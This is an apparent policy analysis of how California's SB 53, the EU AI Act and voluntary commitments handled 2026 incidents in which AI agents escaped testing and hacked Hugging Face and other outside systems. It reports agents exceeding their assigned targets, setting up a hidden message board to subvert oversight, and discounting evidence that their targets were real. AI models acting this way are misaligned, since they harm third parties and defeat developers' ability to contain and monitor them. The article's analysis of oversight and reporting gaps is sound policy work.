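| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and published on 30 July |
| Meta | Outside systems | Meta disclosed it in August |
| OpenAI | A German website, in May | Reuters reported it after the Hugging Face case |
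| Google | Systems of three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September |

Victims, journalists and the companies revealed these cases. No regulator has been publicly credited with finding any of them. Britain's AI Security Institute caught a similar escape in July, but in a test it was running itself on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months when OpenAI made its announcement. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. The Anthropic, Meta and German website cases did not meet it either.

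The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident". In the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal reference site, four kinds of event count:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
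3. any "loss of control of a frontier model" that kills or injures someone;
4. "deceptive techniques" that a model uses to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of its models in any ordinary sense. But nobody died or was hurt, and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion, so the incident did not meet the first three definitions.

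The fourth comes closest. The law exempts tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against assigned targets. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exemption. A lawyer could argue that the exemption did not apply, and that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by setting up a hidden message board. The state would still have had to find that the agents used deception and that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" about loss of control would have helped that argument.

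San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* had already pointed out this gap in autumn 2025, two weeks after the bill reached Newsom. Legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking so that it applied only when someone suffered physical harm, while New York's bill covered incidents with the potential for serious harm. SB 1047 would also have covered events that only raised the risk of critical harm, so it might well have required a report on the Hugging Face incident.

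However, a wider definition would have changed little in late July. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report, so OpenAI would have had until about 4 August, two weeks after it told the public, and the report would have been confidential. The change could have mattered more in May, because if OpenAI had had to tell the state whenever agents escaped a test, California might have heard about the problem more than a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

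The state's other source of information on unreleased models is large developers' summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, which they send every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OpenAI may have sent one that covered the model behind the attack. Outsiders can't check, because legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

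### The promises and the government tests

The voluntary commitments also failed to prevent the incident. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models for hacking ability, and it was running such a test when they escaped. None of the eight promises made that July concerned keeping a model contained during a test. At the time, people worried mostly about what a model would do after release, and they treated testing as the safe stage.

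The promise to share information about risks worked better. Anthropic probably would not have searched its records that week if OpenAI had said nothing. It found its first three cases within a day of starting the search, and no regulator acted as quickly.

Britain's AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, could increasingly sustain long hacking operations, a finding OpenAI itself cited. But the institute relies on companies to give it models, usually shortly before release. The model that did most of the damage was not being prepared for release, so government testers might never have received it.

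### Whether the EU's rules reach a model in testing

The EU was better prepared on paper. The AI Act treats loss of control as a systemic risk and requires developers to report serious incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

The European Commission thinks the Act covers escapes during testing. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run, so the duty would apply even if no customer had ever used the model. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software. If the Act required that report, it must cover at least some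 accidents in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist and thinks the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market or putting it into service. A company that tests a model on its own computers has arguably done neither. The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers make the most sense for something that people can already buy or use. Gori sees no clear consensus on how they apply to models in testing.

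This disagreement is partly about duties and partly about remedies. A developer could have a duty to contain a model during testing even though the AI Office had no product to recall. In that case, the office could still ask questions and impose a fine. The hardest case for the Commission is a model that its developer never intends to release, such as OpenAI's research model, because no later launch would bring it under product law. The Commission could also base its action on GPT-5.6 Sol, since that was not the model OpenAI described as "pre-release".

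Even where the Act applies, its market powers can be ineffective. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, notes that a company can reply that it has shut the model down and is using another. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted its research model by 28 July, before the AI Office had any powers. Pandit would rather examine whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

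The AI Office has concentrated on getting information. In October it sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of how the rules would work. In November the Office asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

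These are the right questions, but the first is a very basic one to be asking four months after OpenAI's announcement. Under the reporting duty, the Commission was supposed to receive that number without asking. When OpenAI failed to report the May incident, the duty had been in force for nine months, but the power to fine companies for ignoring it would not take effect for almost three more months.

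The EU has shown little interest in changing the law. A spokesperson said in September that it already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) linked the announcement to the incidents. That link is doubtful, because the announcement came two days before the office's enforcement powers began, on a date legislators had set in 2024, and ten days is very little time to plan and fund 38 posts.

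### What California did next

California changed course faster. Newsom's office at first defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, Newsom had signed two bills on AI auditing and issued an executive order.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Status in early December |
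|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, on organisations that verify AI safety | Signed by 10 September | 51 | Law |
| AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors | Signed by 10 September | 51 | Law |
| Newsom's executive order | By 18 September | 59 | In force, but directed at state agencies |
| Attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | 118 | Undecided |
| State report on AI safety | 18 November | 120 | Recommendations only |

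The two bills are the only new statutes on the list. According to the Governor of California's summary, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, while AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither bill, as summarised, requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so the incidents can at most have helped them pass. The bills still address a real obstacle, because California will need credible auditors if it ever makes audits compulsory.

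Newsom's order was more clearly a reaction. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order told agencies to speed up work under the two new laws and asked experts how companies and the state could make sure a dangerous model can be shut down. SB 1047 would have required developers to have that ability.

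The November report goes furthest, recommending that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards and that companies have a tested way to shut down their models. Under its proposals, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The proposals are in some respects stricter than SB 1047, which would have let developers write their own safety protocols and contained no such cap.

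These recommendations are not yet binding. The legislature would have to pass them, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about 17 months after the Hugging Face attack, unless two thirds of legislators voted for it to take effect sooner. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five to seven months, it will by then be between five and eleven times what it was at the time of the attack.

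California has meanwhile had to use older law. In his lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has cooperated. It told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

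The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost it far more.

Fifteen states also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The White House obtained its voluntary accord in September. Bills on frontier AI were before Congress, but no federal statute had passed by early December.

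### How much the response proves

The quick and fairly intelligent reaction is evidence that institutions adapt. California's governor moved from defending a disclosure law to proposing mandatory standards in about three months. The AI Office used powers that were only weeks old. Public attention had not faded by November, when the lawsuit, the state report and the EU's second round of questions all arrived.

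The companies learned faster than the governments. By late August OpenAI had put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold and begun to require monitoring of tests like the one that went wrong. It had also told staff to pause the most alarming activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. These changes are substantial but voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse them. California would need something like the standards proposed in November to make them permanent.

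The pessimists have the stronger case about the rules as they stood in July. Governments had written several instruments for the most capable models, and none of them prevented the attack or revealed it. SB 53 did not even require a report, a gap critics had identified before the law took effect.

Governments also depended heavily on what companies chose to tell them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers of the attack, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but leaves out the warning signs in May and June and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network the following week. Anthropic also set the terms when METR later reviewed its incidents, but it improved on OpenAI's terms by making them broader and including access to records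 from outside the period in which the incidents occurred.

A company's first account of an incident can also be too favourable to the company. In July Anthropic thought its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it had disclosed a fourth case and judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but a legislator who relied on its July account would have thought the problem milder.

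### If the first incident could not be undone

All of this learning followed a harm that people could repair. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and kept its records, OpenAI could lock the research model away, and California could spend two months on a report while its hospitals and power grid kept running. The same hearings, subpoenas and expert groups would have done nothing about the harm already under way if a model had helped someone release a dangerous virus or had copied itself to computers that nobody could find. They might still have produced excellent rules for next time.

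An optimist can answer that smaller failures usually precede disasters. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, and they change procedures without waiting for a crash. The Hugging Face attack was arguably a near miss, since the damage was limited and it alarmed people who had previously opposed strict rules. The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is also encouraging, because officials were looking beyond the last incident to a danger that has not yet caused a known disaster.

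But people can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. OpenAI's late May warning did not reach the staff who needed it in July. Anthropic's first case went unnoticed in its records for about three months, and the public learned of the German website only through a news agency. KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models in development had misbehaved at companies that chose not to disclose it. SB 53 makes this harder to find out because, apart from a narrow clause on deception, it requires a report only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred.

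The November report recommends expanding incident reporting. If legislators require developers to report escapes that hurt nobody, California could learn from events like those of May 2026 in time to prevent something worse. A rule again limited to injury or catastrophe could leave the state unaware of an irreversible harm for up to 15 days after the developer discovers it.
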